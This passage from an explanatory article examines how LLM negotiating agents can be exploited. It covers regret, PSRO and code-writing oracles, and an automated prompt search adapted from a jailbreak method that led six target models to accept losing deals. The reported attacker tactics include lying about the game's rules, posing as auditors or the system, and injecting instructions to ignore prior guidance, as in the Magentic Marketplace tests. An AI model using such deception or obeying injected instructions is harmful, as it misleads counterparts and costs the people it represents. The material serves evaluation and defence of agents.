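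Regret does not measure exploitability, since a strategy can belong to the equilibrium mix and still have an opponent that takes most of the surplus from it. If Flexible is the ordinary counterpart, Flexible's own exploitability is 10, because Rigid gets 30 from it and another Flexible player gets 20. Soft's exploitability is also 10, because Rigid gets 40 from it and Flexible gets 30, but only Soft has any regret.

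*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) points out that a strategy can also have high regret without being exploited. If a fourth strategy walked away from every negotiation, it would earn 0 and have a regret of 15 because it would miss every chance of a good deal.

A best-response graph gives more detail about who does well against whom. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, use such graphs to study whether pricing programs end up keeping prices high together. They draw an arrow from one strategy to another and weight it by

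$$\frac{\text{average payoff of the first strategy against the second}}{\text{highest average payoff of any strategy against the second}}.$$

An arrow of weight 1 from one strategy to another means that no strategy in the pool does better than the first against the second. In the invented game, Rigid has arrows of weight 1 to Flexible and to Soft, and Flexible has one to Rigid. Flexible's arrow to Soft has weight 0.75, because Flexible earns 30 against Soft and Rigid earns 40.

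The equilibrium contains both Rigid and Flexible because the arrows between them run in both directions, but only one of the arrows involves exploitation. Rigid takes 30 from Flexible, whereas Flexible's best reply to Rigid is to settle for 10. A reader needs the payoffs as well as the graph to tell the two arrows apart.

This kind of analysis can be sensitive to measurement error. If Rigid earned 26 against Flexible instead of 30, its share of the equilibrium would fall from 50% to 37.5%, and at 20 it would fall to zero. Smithline and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by bootstrapping, which *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes. The researcher draws a random sample from the recorded negotiations, the same size as the original data and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic. Doing this many times shows how much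 the result depends on which negotiations were recorded. Running more negotiations between the same models can narrow this uncertainty, but it cannot show how the table would look with a different pool.

A game can also have several equilibria, and a strategy may have zero regret in one and high regret in another. Luo and colleagues use the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads its weight most evenly across strategies. This keeps the broadest set of strategies in the comparison, but it is a convention, and real firms may settle on a different equilibrium.

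### What the rigid strategy exposed

Tough revealed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. In this pool, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and had the best trade-off between joint welfare and fairness. Two models from one company are too few to establish a general link between resisting exploitation and reaching outcomes that benefit both sides, but the result is evidence against the idea that a negotiator can protect itself only by being uncooperative.

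Tough succeeded even though nobody had to search for it. It is a fixed rule that a supplier could write in a few lines of code without knowing anything about the model on the other side. An attacker that adapted its demand to each model should do at least as well, since it could fall back on Tough.

The weakness could take two forms that call for different remedies. A model might accept a poor share, or it might refuse but keep talking while delay reduces the value of its outside option. Accepting a poor share may not be a mistake, because Tough is a program that cannot make concessions, whereas a person who makes an extreme demand may be bluffing. The best reply to Tough is to accept any share that beats the outside option and otherwise to leave at once.

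That reply is safe in a single negotiation, but a target that always gives in to rigid opponents gives every opponent a reason to be rigid. In the invented game, Rigid is profitable because Flexible is willing to settle for 10. A firm whose agent handles thousands of negotiations might do better to refuse such offers, even if each refusal leaves it worse off in that negotiation, provided suppliers notice and change their behaviour. A payoff table for single encounters leaves out this benefit.

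Strategic guidance in the prompt reduced what Smithline and colleagues call blatant mistakes. In this game, one such mistake would be accepting items worth less than the discounted outside option, and instructing the model to compare the two before it replies can help prevent it. A model that avoids these mistakes could still bargain poorly, for example by always accepting the smallest share worth more than its outside option.

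### The limit of a fixed pool

A low exploitability score in the Michigan study means only that no strategy in the pool exploited the target much. The pool contained no attackers built separately for each target.

Luo and colleagues show how much such a score can miss, using a game small enough to solve exactly. They took three well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and calculated the best response to each. With a cooperative partner, all three scored between about 58 and 60, so they would look almost equally good in a pool of cooperative players. When each strategy faced its best response, the one that always cooperates dropped to about 12, as did the one that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Tit for Tat stayed at about 60, because the most profitable way to play against it is to cooperate.

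The exact calculation works because the players in this game have only two possible moves and respond only to the previous round, which is not true of a negotiation in ordinary language.

### Adding new best responses to the pool

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) offer a partial solution by letting the pool grow. The "oracle" is any method that can find a good reply to a given mix of opponents. The procedure repeats the following steps:

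1. Have all the strategies in the pool play one another and fill in the payoff table.
2. Compute an equilibrium mix $\sigma$ from the table.
3. Search outside the pool for a strategy that earns as much as possible against that mix, $\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \sigma}[u(\pi, \pi')]$.
4. Add the new strategy to the pool and start again.

In the invented game, the equilibrium mix is half Rigid and half Flexible, and each earns 15. Suppose the search finds a new strategy, Tester, which holds out briefly at first. If the other side concedes, Tester keeps demanding more. Otherwise, it accepts what is on offer. Ignoring losses from delay, Tester earns 10 against Rigid and 30 against Flexible, for an average of 20 against the mix. This is more than any strategy in the old pool earns, so Tester joins the pool.

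Now suppose two Testers split the surplus evenly, Rigid gets 30 from Tester, and Flexible gets 10 from Tester. The new equilibrium is half Rigid and half Tester, each earning 15 again. Flexible earns 10 against this mix, so adding Tester to the pool raises its regret from 0 to 5 even though its behaviour has not changed.

The loop can stop when the search, called the oracle, finds no strategy that beats the equilibrium mix. A weak oracle may miss such a strategy and end the loop too early, so the reliability of a PSRO result depends on its oracle. The oracle is usually deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network over millions or billions of simulated games. That is practical when programs exchange structured offers, as in Konicki and colleagues' bargaining game, but very expensive when every move requires a reply from a large language model.

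Konicki and colleagues found that the loop approached equilibrium faster when new strategies trained against a subgame perfect equilibrium rather than an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires sensible play at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat, such as a player's threat to walk away from a deal that would benefit that player. A strategy trained against it may learn to give in to threats that a sensible opponent would never carry out.

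*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) had already applied the loop to conversations in which language models traded fruit or scheduled meetings. Each strategy was a tone for the model to adopt, such as "calm" or "assertive". Searching over tones takes much less computation than searching over complete strategies, but it can find only weaknesses that a tone can exploit.

### Strategies written as code

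A newer version has a language model write each new strategy as a program. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and either the code of the opponents in the current equilibrium or a description of how they play. The model then wrote a program to beat those opponents. In some versions it also received the program's score and could revise the program. People can read the code to see which weakness a strategy relies on, which is hard to do with a neural network.

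Hennes and colleagues tested the method on repeated rock-paper-scissors and a small version of poker, not on negotiation. In rock-paper-scissors, they played the final strategies against 43 hand-written programs in matches of 1,000 throws. The table shows the mean score against all 43 programs and the largest loss to any one of them, averaged over five runs of each method.

| How the method finds new strategies | Mean score | Loss to the worst opponent |
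|---|---|---|
| Code improved by an evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Code revised after feedback, with opponents' code visible | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Code revised after feedback, with descriptions of opponents | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| Code written in one attempt, with descriptions of opponents | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |

All the code-writing versions did far better than the neural network. The evolutionary search, which generates many variants of a program and improves the successful ones, had the smallest worst loss, but its results varied so much between runs that its advantage over the two revision methods is uncertain. It also won much less on average. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak opponents drop out of the equilibrium, so the search concentrates on strong ones and gains little from finding programs that beat the rest.

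This is a drawback for anyone looking for weaknesses in one particular negotiator. In the invented game, Soft is not part of the equilibrium, so the loop would never search for the best way to exploit it, even if a real company were using Soft. Researchers can fix this by keeping the oracle and replacing the equilibrium mix with the single target, as they do when they train a new opponent against one language model.

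A supplier using code-writing oracles against a commercial negotiator would also have to work from transcripts or a description of the target's behaviour, because it could not read that behaviour in source code. In the rock-paper-scissors test, replacing the opponents' code with descriptions cut the revision method's mean score from about 160 to 99. Those descriptions could draw on the code itself, so descriptions based on a limited number of negotiations might be even less useful.

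The worst losses in the table also come from a fixed pool, the 43 programs used for evaluation. PSRO searches for strategies without a fixed pool, but Hennes and colleagues still needed one to estimate how exploitable the results were.

### Comparing negotiators with a known equilibrium

For some simple games, researchers can calculate an equilibrium directly, without a pool of strategies. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop study, tests language models in such auctions, markets and public goods games. It compares their results with the equilibrium and also pits them against rational and adversarial opponents. The models systematically departed from equilibrium. They conceded too much, were vulnerable to strategic pressure and to anchoring (being influenced by a number mentioned early on), and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

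When a game's equilibrium is known, a researcher can calculate how much an agent loses by a mistake without testing it against any opponents. In a textbook auction, two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder's private value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and in equilibrium each bids half its value. Against an equilibrium rival, an agent that values the item at 80 should therefore bid 40, which wins 80% of the time and earns 32 on average. If it bids 70 against the same rival, it always wins but earns only 10, which is 22 less on average.

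Departing from equilibrium is not always a weakness, however. In a standard public goods game, the equilibrium is to contribute nothing to a shared fund, because each player keeps more money that way. A selfish partner can take advantage of a model that contributes, but a group of contributing models earns more than a group of equilibrium players. Comparing a model's play with equilibrium is also less clear in bargaining with private values, because two equilibria can divide the same surplus very differently.

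## An automatic prompt search rewarded only by profit

A search for the best response to one particular negotiator needs only a fixed target and a score for each strategy it tries. It doesn't have to find an equilibrium or maintain a pool of rivals. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues described a program that searches this way. It rewrote a language-model attacker's instructions, had each version bargain with the target, and kept the versions that earned the most. Nobody suggested tactics to the program or graded its messages.

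The search tried at most 60 prompts per target in each game. The attackers it found made all six target models lose money on average in a simple bargaining game, even though the targets could have refused to deal and lost nothing.

### Varying the prompt and keeping what pays

The method modifies Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a technique for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. TAP writes variations on a prompt, scores them, drops the weak ones and repeats. In the original, a language model judges how well each variation worked, but Wang and colleagues use the attacker's surplus as the score.

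Against a fixed target, the loop runs as follows:

1. Start with one or more prompts for the attacker.
2. Write $L$ variations on each prompt.
3. Have an attacker with each new prompt play $K$ negotiations against the target, and average its surplus.
4. Keep the $M$ prompts with the highest averages.
5. Go back to step 2 with those prompts. After $I$ rounds, return the prompt with the highest average.

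The search generated three variations per prompt (the branching factor), kept four prompts per round (the width) and ran for five rounds (the depth). A full round therefore tests 4 × 3 = 12 prompts, and five full rounds test 60. A search that starts from a single prompt takes two rounds to fill the pool, so it tests 3 prompts in the first round, 9 in the second and 12 in each of the other three, for a total of 48.

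Wang and colleagues do not give a value for $K$, the number of negotiations per prompt, so the total number of negotiations in the search is unknown. If $K$ was 20, as in their final tests, 60 prompts would take 1,200 negotiations for each target in each game. If it was 3, they would take 180. A supplier could hide 180 trial negotiations among its ordinary business much more easily than 1,200.

The attacker always ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the search changed only its prompt. The search could change how the attacker talked but not the format of its offers. Before the search, the attacker and the target had the same kind of short prompt, with the rules, the agent's role and private value, the format for offers, an instruction to maximise its own payoff, and a reminder that it did not need to reveal private information. The targets were therefore nearly bare models. A company would normally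 add its own instructions and checks, which might change the results.

The search scores prompts by the profit they earn, so no judge has to decide whether a message is manipulative or just tough. That decision is difficult, and a harmless-looking message can do more damage than a suspicious one. A real supplier could also run this search without knowing the target's costs, because it only needs to know its own profit.

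The disadvantage is that an average surplus carries very little information. If the talks fail, a prompt that nearly persuaded the target to accept a terrible offer scores zero, the same as a prompt that never had a chance. The attacker can read the target's replies and adapt during a negotiation, but the search uses only the average surplus to choose which prompts to keep for the next round.

### Four games

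The two sides alternated for at most ten turns, and on each turn could send a message, take an action or do both. Neither saw the other's private value. These values did not change between negotiations.

In ultimatum bargaining, the earlier example, the parties divide 100 and each has a cost of 30. The textbook game allows a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but here either side could make proposals and counterproposals.

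In bilateral trade, the attacker is the buyer in the chip rental from the opening example. The rental is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40.

In the first-price auction, the higher of two sealed bids again wins and the winner pays its own bid, but here both bidders value the item at 30. They can also talk before bidding, so an attacker can try to persuade its rival to bid low.

In the provision-point game, two parties can fund a shared project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. Each privately commits a sum. If the two sums total at least 100, the project goes ahead and both parties pay what they committed. Otherwise, neither pays. Neither would fund the project alone, but both gain if they share the cost so that each pays less than 70.

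### Ultimatum bargaining: losses for all six targets

The six targets were GPT-5.2 itself, OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS-120B, and four models from Chinese developers. After each search, Wang and colleagues played 20 new negotiations with the original attacker and 20 with the optimised one. The table gives the average surpluses, and its last column shows how much of the 100 the target received when it agreed to a deal. The target needed 30 to break even.

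| Target | Attacker's surplus before search | Attacker's surplus after search | Target's surplus after search | Target's average share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 12.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 14.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.9 |

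As in the price example, an attacker surplus above 40 means that the target accepted a loss. If an agreement gives the attacker $u_A$ and the target $u_T$, the two shares add up to 100, and subtracting each party's cost gives

$$s_A + s_T = (u_A - 30) + (u_T - 30) = 40.$$

If the attacker's surplus $s_A$ is more than 40, the target's surplus $s_T$ must be negative. The same is true of their average surpluses, because both sides get zero surplus when talks fail.

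The averages also set a minimum on how often the target lost. The attacker can gain at most 70 in one negotiation, by taking the whole 100. To average $m$, it must gain more than 40 in at least a fraction $(m-40)/30$ of negotiations. For GLM-4.6 this fraction is 51%, so the target lost on at least 11 of the 20 deals.

GPT-OSS-120B's results show no variation, so it apparently accepted a 95–5 split in all 20 negotiations. MiniMax-M2.5's average and interval match 19 deals at 88–12 and one at 85–15. The attackers facing these two models had found an offer that worked nearly every time.

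GPT-5.2 was less predictable. Its seven apparent failures to agree may have been refusals, but some could have been formatting errors, which would not show that the model resisted the attack. According to the paper's main text, the analysis excludes negotiations with invalid actions, but an appendix describes invalid offers in this game as automatic rejections.

The original attacker was told to maximise its own payoff, but it earned only between 20.25 and 22.00 on average, close to the 20 it would get from an even split. An evaluation that used only this attacker would have found almost no difference between the six targets.

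Part of the attacker's gain could come from ordinary hard bargaining. A 70–30 split gives the attacker 40 and leaves the target exactly at its cost, so a stubborn bargainer could approach 40 without the target making a loss. Kimi-K2's attacker gained 21.15 through the search, with 18.75 of that below the 40 mark and only 2.40 above it. GPT-OSS-120B's attacker gained 19.50 below the mark and 25.00 above it. If the original attacker had been tougher, Kimi-K2 might have looked hardly exploitable, but GPT-OSS-120B would still have had a serious problem.

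### Similar gains in the other games

The search raised the attacker's average surplus for every target in the other three games too.

| Target | Auction, before → after | Trade, before → after | Shared project, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.20 → 29.15 | 29.10 → 60.26 | 14.50 → 70.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.49 → 20.49 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.00 → 45.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.80 → 24.05 | 24.55 → 48.50 | 17.25 → 39.00 |
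| GLM-4.6 | 9.15 → 27.60 | 24.80 → 45.25 | 16.00 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.68 → 40.50 | 19.75 → 30.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.62 → 16.80 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.50 → 31.30 |

In bilateral trade, 40 is again the most a buyer can gain without the seller losing money, and five of the six averages are higher. If every sale closed, GPT-OSS-120B rented out the chip for about 20 on average, half its cost, and GPT-5.2 for about 43, just above its cost.

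The same threshold applies to the shared project. An attacker with a surplus above 40 has contributed less than 30, so the target must have paid more than the 70 the project is worth to it. The attacker facing GPT-OSS-120B earned 70 every time, which is possible only if it paid nothing and GPT-OSS-120B covered the full 100. The attacker facing MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 39. The two surpluses add up to at most 40, so MiniMax-M2.5 kept at most 1 on average.

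In the auction, a target can do very badly without making a loss, because the losing bidder pays nothing. GPT-OSS-120B's attacker earned 29.15 out of a possible 30, so it won the item for less than 1 on average. The target could have outbid it by offering 5 and made a profit of 25. A test that checks only for losses would not detect this missed profit.

Across all four games, the smallest gain was 6.00, against Qwen3-32B in the auction, and the largest was 55.50, against GPT-OSS-120B in the shared project. Most of the gains are far too large to be due to chance, but the smallest is less certain. Its p-value is 0.023, so chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about 2% of the time, and one such result among 24 comparisons is not surprising.

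### Lucky winners and fresh negotiations

The optimised attackers' scores from the search would have been too high, because the search selected them partly for lucky scores. The size of this bias depends on how many prompts compete and how noisy their scores are.

Suppose the 12 prompts in the last round are equally good. The search runs 20 negotiations with each, and the attacker's surplus varies between negotiations with a standard deviation of 10, about the same as GLM-4.6's results in ultimatum bargaining. Each prompt's average then has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{20} \approx 2.24$. Some averages come out too high by chance, and the search picks the highest.

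The expected size of the error depends on how far the largest of 12 random draws tends to lie above the mean. Tables made for factory quality control contain the answer. SPC for Excel's *Control Chart Constants* gives a constant called d2 as 3.258 for samples of 12. This is the expected distance between the largest and smallest of 12 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, according to Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*. The distribution is symmetric, so the largest draw lies half that distance above the mean, or about 1.63. The winner therefore looks better than it is by about

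$$1.63 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 3.6.$$

All 12 prompts are equally good in this example, so the winner's apparent advantage is entirely luck.

Real prompts differ in quality, which reduces the error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the general case. If $e$ is the standard error of each average, $s$ is the standard deviation of the prompts' true quality, and $\kappa$ is the expected largest draw (1.63 here), the expected error is

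$$\kappa \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

If the 12 prompts differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's score overstates its quality by about 1.5 points instead of 3.6. The winner's true quality is also about 7.4 points above the average prompt's, so the search has found something useful.

Scoring the winning prompt again in new negotiations removes the bias, because their results played no part in choosing it. Wang and colleagues did this with the final 20 negotiations, so their reported gains do not include the bias.

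The unknown value of $K$ still matters because it affects how good the winning prompt is. With a single negotiation per prompt and the same spread in true quality, the winner would be only about 3.6 points better than average instead of 7.4. The search would often discard a strong prompt after one unlucky result. If $K$ was small, a search with more negotiations per prompt might have found more damaging attackers.

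Hu and Tang show that the bias can be much larger in practice. They ran loops in which small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions into categories. Each loop kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. With only 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on items the loop had never used. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, an established program for improving prompts, had the same problem. With 16 items, its measured improvement on one task was 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2.

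Fresh tests remove the bias on average, but a single estimate can still be wrong. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions from their loops on 64 unused items, the estimated improvement was typically off by 5.7 points. For 20 negotiations with a standard deviation of 10, a 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus about 4.7 points.

The same experiments point to a possible weakness in the profit search. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the version they came from. According to its pseudocode, the profit search keeps only the new variations in each round and discards the prompts that produced them. If rewriting usually makes negotiation prompts worse too, the search could discard its best prompt partway through. But discarding old prompts also prevents one with a lucky score from blocking better ones later, which may happen in loops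 that keep the top-scoring prompt until another beats it.

Wang and colleagues label their confidence intervals as intervals for the attacker's gain, but they appear to be intervals for its final average. All 24 are centred on that average. In ultimatum bargaining, for example, GPT-OSS-120B's attacker gained 44.50, but the interval printed beside that gain is 65.0 to 65.0. For GPT-5.2 in the same game, the printed interval is 25.28 to 52.92. Subtracting the original attacker's average of 20.25 gives a gain of roughly 5 to 33, though the true range is a little wider because the original average is also uncertain.

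The final negotiations also used the same private values as the search. Testing the winning prompts with new values would show whether the search had found a general weakness or only numbers that work well in one game.

### Kinds of tactic

Wang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group similar messages and see how the attackers earned their profits. A language model then named the resulting 21 groups across the four games. Some groups contain ordinary bargaining, such as proposing an equal split or trading small concessions, because the groups cover everything the optimised attackers did.

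Many attackers made false claims about the rules or the scoring. In ultimatum bargaining, some claimed that the software displayed the two shares the wrong way round and that a tiny offer was therefore generous. Others gave a false formula for the surplus. In the auction, some attackers claimed that the system accepted only very low bids. In the shared-project game, some warned that the system might record only the first commitment and said the target should therefore cover nearly the whole cost.

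A target that accepts such a claim can lose money while trying to maximise its payoff. Even if its arithmetic is correct, it is applying the wrong rules. Better reasoning alone might not help, because the target also has to rely on its own instructions rather than the other side's account of them.

Attackers also posed as an authority, such as an auditor, a procurement office or the system running the test. They typically told the target to accept at once and sometimes threatened a penalty for further bargaining. In the chip rental, one attacker invented a price index with an approved range of 18 to 30, below the seller's cost of 40. Some of these messages were prompt injections, which told the target to ignore its earlier instructions.

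Several of the false authorities claimed that the negotiation was an evaluation that rewarded quick agreement. This claim may have been unusually believable because the negotiation really was a test, and the targets had only a short description of an artificial game to check it against. A company's purchasing agent, with order histories and a named supplier, would have more reason to doubt it.

Other tactics are familiar from human negotiation. Attackers anchored, for example by opening with a 76–24 split and offering a short list of similar ones, or by claiming they could contribute at most 20 to the shared project. One attacker later raised this supposed limit to 40. Buyers also created urgency by mentioning another offer that would soon expire.

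Some buyers probed for the seller's lowest acceptable price. They promised to close the deal immediately, asked how low the seller could go, and raised their offers until the seller agreed. In one example, the buyer's offers rose from 28 to 40, exactly the seller's cost. A buyer who closes at that price takes the whole gain from trade, and the seller breaks even.

Fake instructions were clearly a large part of what the search found. Going by the descriptions, 11 of the 21 groups listed by Wang and colleagues involve messages that imitate an official or a system instruction. Some of these are borderline, and a group may contain many messages or only a few, so the count doesn't show which tactics were most common. Still, the list makes it hard to accept, without more evidence, their claim that the attackers did not rely mainly on jailbreaks or prompt injection.

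The groups also don't show which tactics caused the losses. A message that misstates the rules usually comes with an extreme offer, and the target might have accepted that offer anyway. The Michigan study's rigid program made no arguments and still did well against some models. Repeating the same offers without the false claims would separate the two effects. If GPT-OSS-120B still accepted 95–5, its weakness would lie in how it evaluates offers rather than in being misled about the rules.

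### Rules distilled from the losses

Wang and colleagues also used the recorded negotiations to protect the targets. They selected those in which the target had lost money or, in the auction, the attacker had earned at least 25. They then had each target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules and added the list to its prompt. Against the same attacker, all six targets then made a profit in ultimatum bargaining, from an average of 1.55 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.30 for GPT-5.2. Even GPT-5.2 got less than half of the 20 that an equal split would have given it. Average target surplus also became positive in the trade and project games, and the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any auction. A real attacker would respond by searching again. Wang and colleagues report only preliminary evidence, without figures, that the protected targets held up against newly optimised attackers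 in most settings, while a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair.

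## Generating 30,000 unusual arguments from Wikipedia articles

An automatic search can only try ideas that the language model writing the prompts comes up with, and those tend to be conventional. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that models asked for manipulative negotiating tactics suggested anchoring, planned concessions and appeals to authority, which the research literature already covers. To get stranger suggestions, the Microsoft Research team gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles to draw on. It wrote about 30,000 strategies, and a buyer agent tried them on three different sellers. Unlike a search guided by profit, this method gave the model no feedback on which strategies worked.

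### Hand-written manipulation in Magentic Marketplace

The idea came from an earlier Microsoft test, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), in which people wrote the attacks. The test simulated a market where some language models shop on behalf of customers and others represent restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent looks for a business that offers everything the customer wants, asks questions, receives proposals and pays for one.

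In the manipulation tests, some businesses had dishonest descriptions. They claimed awards they had never won, invented satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two other kinds of description contained prompt injections. One imitated a system instruction to choose that business, and the other added a fake emergency and accusations against competitors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were far more vulnerable. Injections often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business, and the two small models were also swayed by fake credentials and false claims of popularity.

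Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness, a preference for whichever proposal arrived first. Every model shared it, choosing the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 always did. This preference does not hurt customers when the competing businesses are identical, as they were in a related test of listing order. Where prices differ, it would let a fast, expensive business beat a slow, cheap one without any manipulation.

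Huang and colleagues wanted a much larger and stranger collection than these five hand-written tactics.

### From an encyclopedia article to a strategy

The model received each article with a description of the negotiation and wrote roughly 12 strategies based on the article. Some articles covered relevant subjects such as marketing and game theory, while others covered Soviet history, climate science or ancient trade routes.

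One article was about activation functions, the formulas that determine how strongly a unit in a neural network responds to its input. With some of these formulas, the output levels off as the input grows. The model turned this into an argument in which the buyer claims that its payment software has levelled off in the same way and cannot pay more than \$3 per coffee bean.

Huang and colleagues turned each strategy into a prompt specifying the buyer agent's behavior, tactics and goals. The buyer was OpenAI's GPT-5 (GPT-5.1, according to a note in the post). The agent wrote its own messages, so the same strategy could lead to quite different conversations.

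### Ten coffee beans and 30 dollars

The seller has 10 coffee beans, each worth \$4 to it. The buyer values each bean at \$8 and has \$30 in cash. They have five turns to make offers and counteroffers, accept, or walk away. Any price between \$4 and \$8 per bean benefits both sides, and a seller that accepts less than \$4 loses money.

The buyer's small budget gives it an unusually strong reason to seek a loss-making deal. At \$4 or more per bean, the buyer cannot afford all ten. The table shows the most whole beans it can buy at each of four prices, and what each side gains.

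| Price per bean | Beans sold | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$6 | 5 | \$10 | \$10 |
| \$4 | 7 | \$28 | \$0 |
| \$3 | 10 | \$50 | −\$10 |
| \$2 | 10 | \$60 | −\$20 |

A buyer can gain at most \$28 without causing the seller a loss. At \$3 per bean, the limit in the payment-software story, it can buy everything and gain \$50.

### How often the sellers took a loss

GPT-5 first played 1,000 rounds against itself with no strategic instructions, and neither side took a loss on any deal. When the buyer used the generated strategies, GPT-5 as the seller took a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Qwen3-4B sometimes lost nearly everything it had.

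The rise for GPT-5 is probably not due to chance. If its true loss rate without strategies were also 0.5%, it would get through 1,000 rounds without a loss less than 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues don't report results without strategies for the other two sellers, so Qwen3-4B might have had some of its losses against an ordinary buyer too.

The gap between Gemini and GPT-5 is harder to judge because the post gives the number of negotiations only as "thousands". If each model took part in 1,000, the rates would mean 2 losses versus 5, which could easily be luck. The difference would be clear with 30,000 each, or 60 losses versus 150.

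The loss rates also leave out any hard bargaining that stopped at \$4 or above. Some strategies may have caused no losses simply because they never led the buyer to ask for a price below \$4. The share of low offers that the sellers accepted would be a more useful figure.

The generated strategies made the conversations more varied. Huang and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words a model's texts have in common. A score near 1 means the texts are nearly the same. Samples of 1,000 negotiations scored 0.85 without the strategies and 0.47 with them.

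That is a large difference in wording, but it doesn't show that the buyers used many different tactics. A thousand buyers could each tell a different story about why they can pay only \$2, and the score would be low even though they all used the same tactic. The comparison is also between one repeated prompt and as many as 1,000 different ones. To find out what Wikipedia contributed, the researchers could have measured the same number of strategies written without any articles.

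### What a loss rate of 0.5% can mean

Huang and colleagues warn that a shopping agent that lost money on one transaction in 200 would be a significant risk at scale. That 0.5% loss rate applies when every counterpart attacks, picks its strategies from this pool at random and never learns from the results. Most real counterparts will not attack, which would lower the rate, but one that does will repeat whatever works, which would raise it.

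Let $q_i$ be the probability that strategy $i$ gets the seller to accept a loss. If every strategy is tried equally often, the loss rate over a pool of $n$ strategies is the average

$$\bar{q} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i.$$

An average success rate of 0.5% across 30,000 strategies could mean that 150 strategies always work and the rest never do, or that every strategy works once in 200 attempts. If the researchers tried each strategy once, they would expect the negotiator to lose 150 times in either case.

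The two pools are worth very different amounts to a buyer that can choose its strategy. Suppose the buyer gets five beans at \$6 each in an ordinary negotiation, for a surplus of \$10, and all ten at \$2 each after a successful attack, for a surplus of \$60. Suppose also that a failed attack still ends in the ordinary deal.

| | 150 strategies always work | Every strategy works once in 200 attempts |
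|---|---|---|
| Loss rate over the whole pool | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss rate with the best strategy | 100% | 0.5% |
| Buyer's mean surplus with the best strategy | \$60 | \$10.25 |
| Seller's exploitability by this pool | \$50 | \$0.25 |

If a few strategies always work, a buyer that tries strategies at random needs 200 attempts on average to find one, and has a 95% chance of finding one within 600. It can then use that strategy every time. Over 1,000 negotiations, including the ones spent searching, it would earn about \$40,000 more than an ordinary buyer. If every strategy instead had the same small chance of working, it would earn only \$250 more.

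The best strategy in a pool is at least as good as the average, so the pooled rate sets a lower limit on what a buyer who can choose any strategy can achieve. For Qwen3-4B, even this lower limit is serious, because at the prices assumed above, a buyer that succeeds 17.1% of the time would gain about \$8.55 more per negotiation than an ordinary buyer. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the lower limit is close to zero, and the pooled rates put no useful upper limit on the damage.

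Gemini could therefore be more exploitable than GPT-5 despite its lower loss rate. An attacker would gain more from one strategy that always worked on Gemini than from hundreds that each worked on GPT-5 occasionally.

Huang and colleagues report one pooled rate per seller and plot each negotiation as a dot, but they don't give results for individual strategies. They write that the strategies "consistently compromised even frontier models". With a loss rate of 0.5%, that could be true of only a small part of the pool.

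Repeating the successful strategies would show whether they work reliably or succeeded by luck. If 150 strategies each caused a loss on their first trial, running each of them 20 more times would take only 3,000 negotiations. Nearly all of these would end in a loss if the strategies work reliably, and about 15 would if the first successes were luck. The actual number is probably somewhere in between. For example, 1,500 strategies that each work one time in ten would also give a pooled rate of 0.5%, and the reruns would then produce about 300 losses.

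An attacker may be able to do better than these reruns suggest. Part of the variation comes from the buyer, which writes new messages each time it follows a strategy. An attacker could instead save the exact messages from a successful negotiation and send them again.

### Did the arguments work because they were strange?

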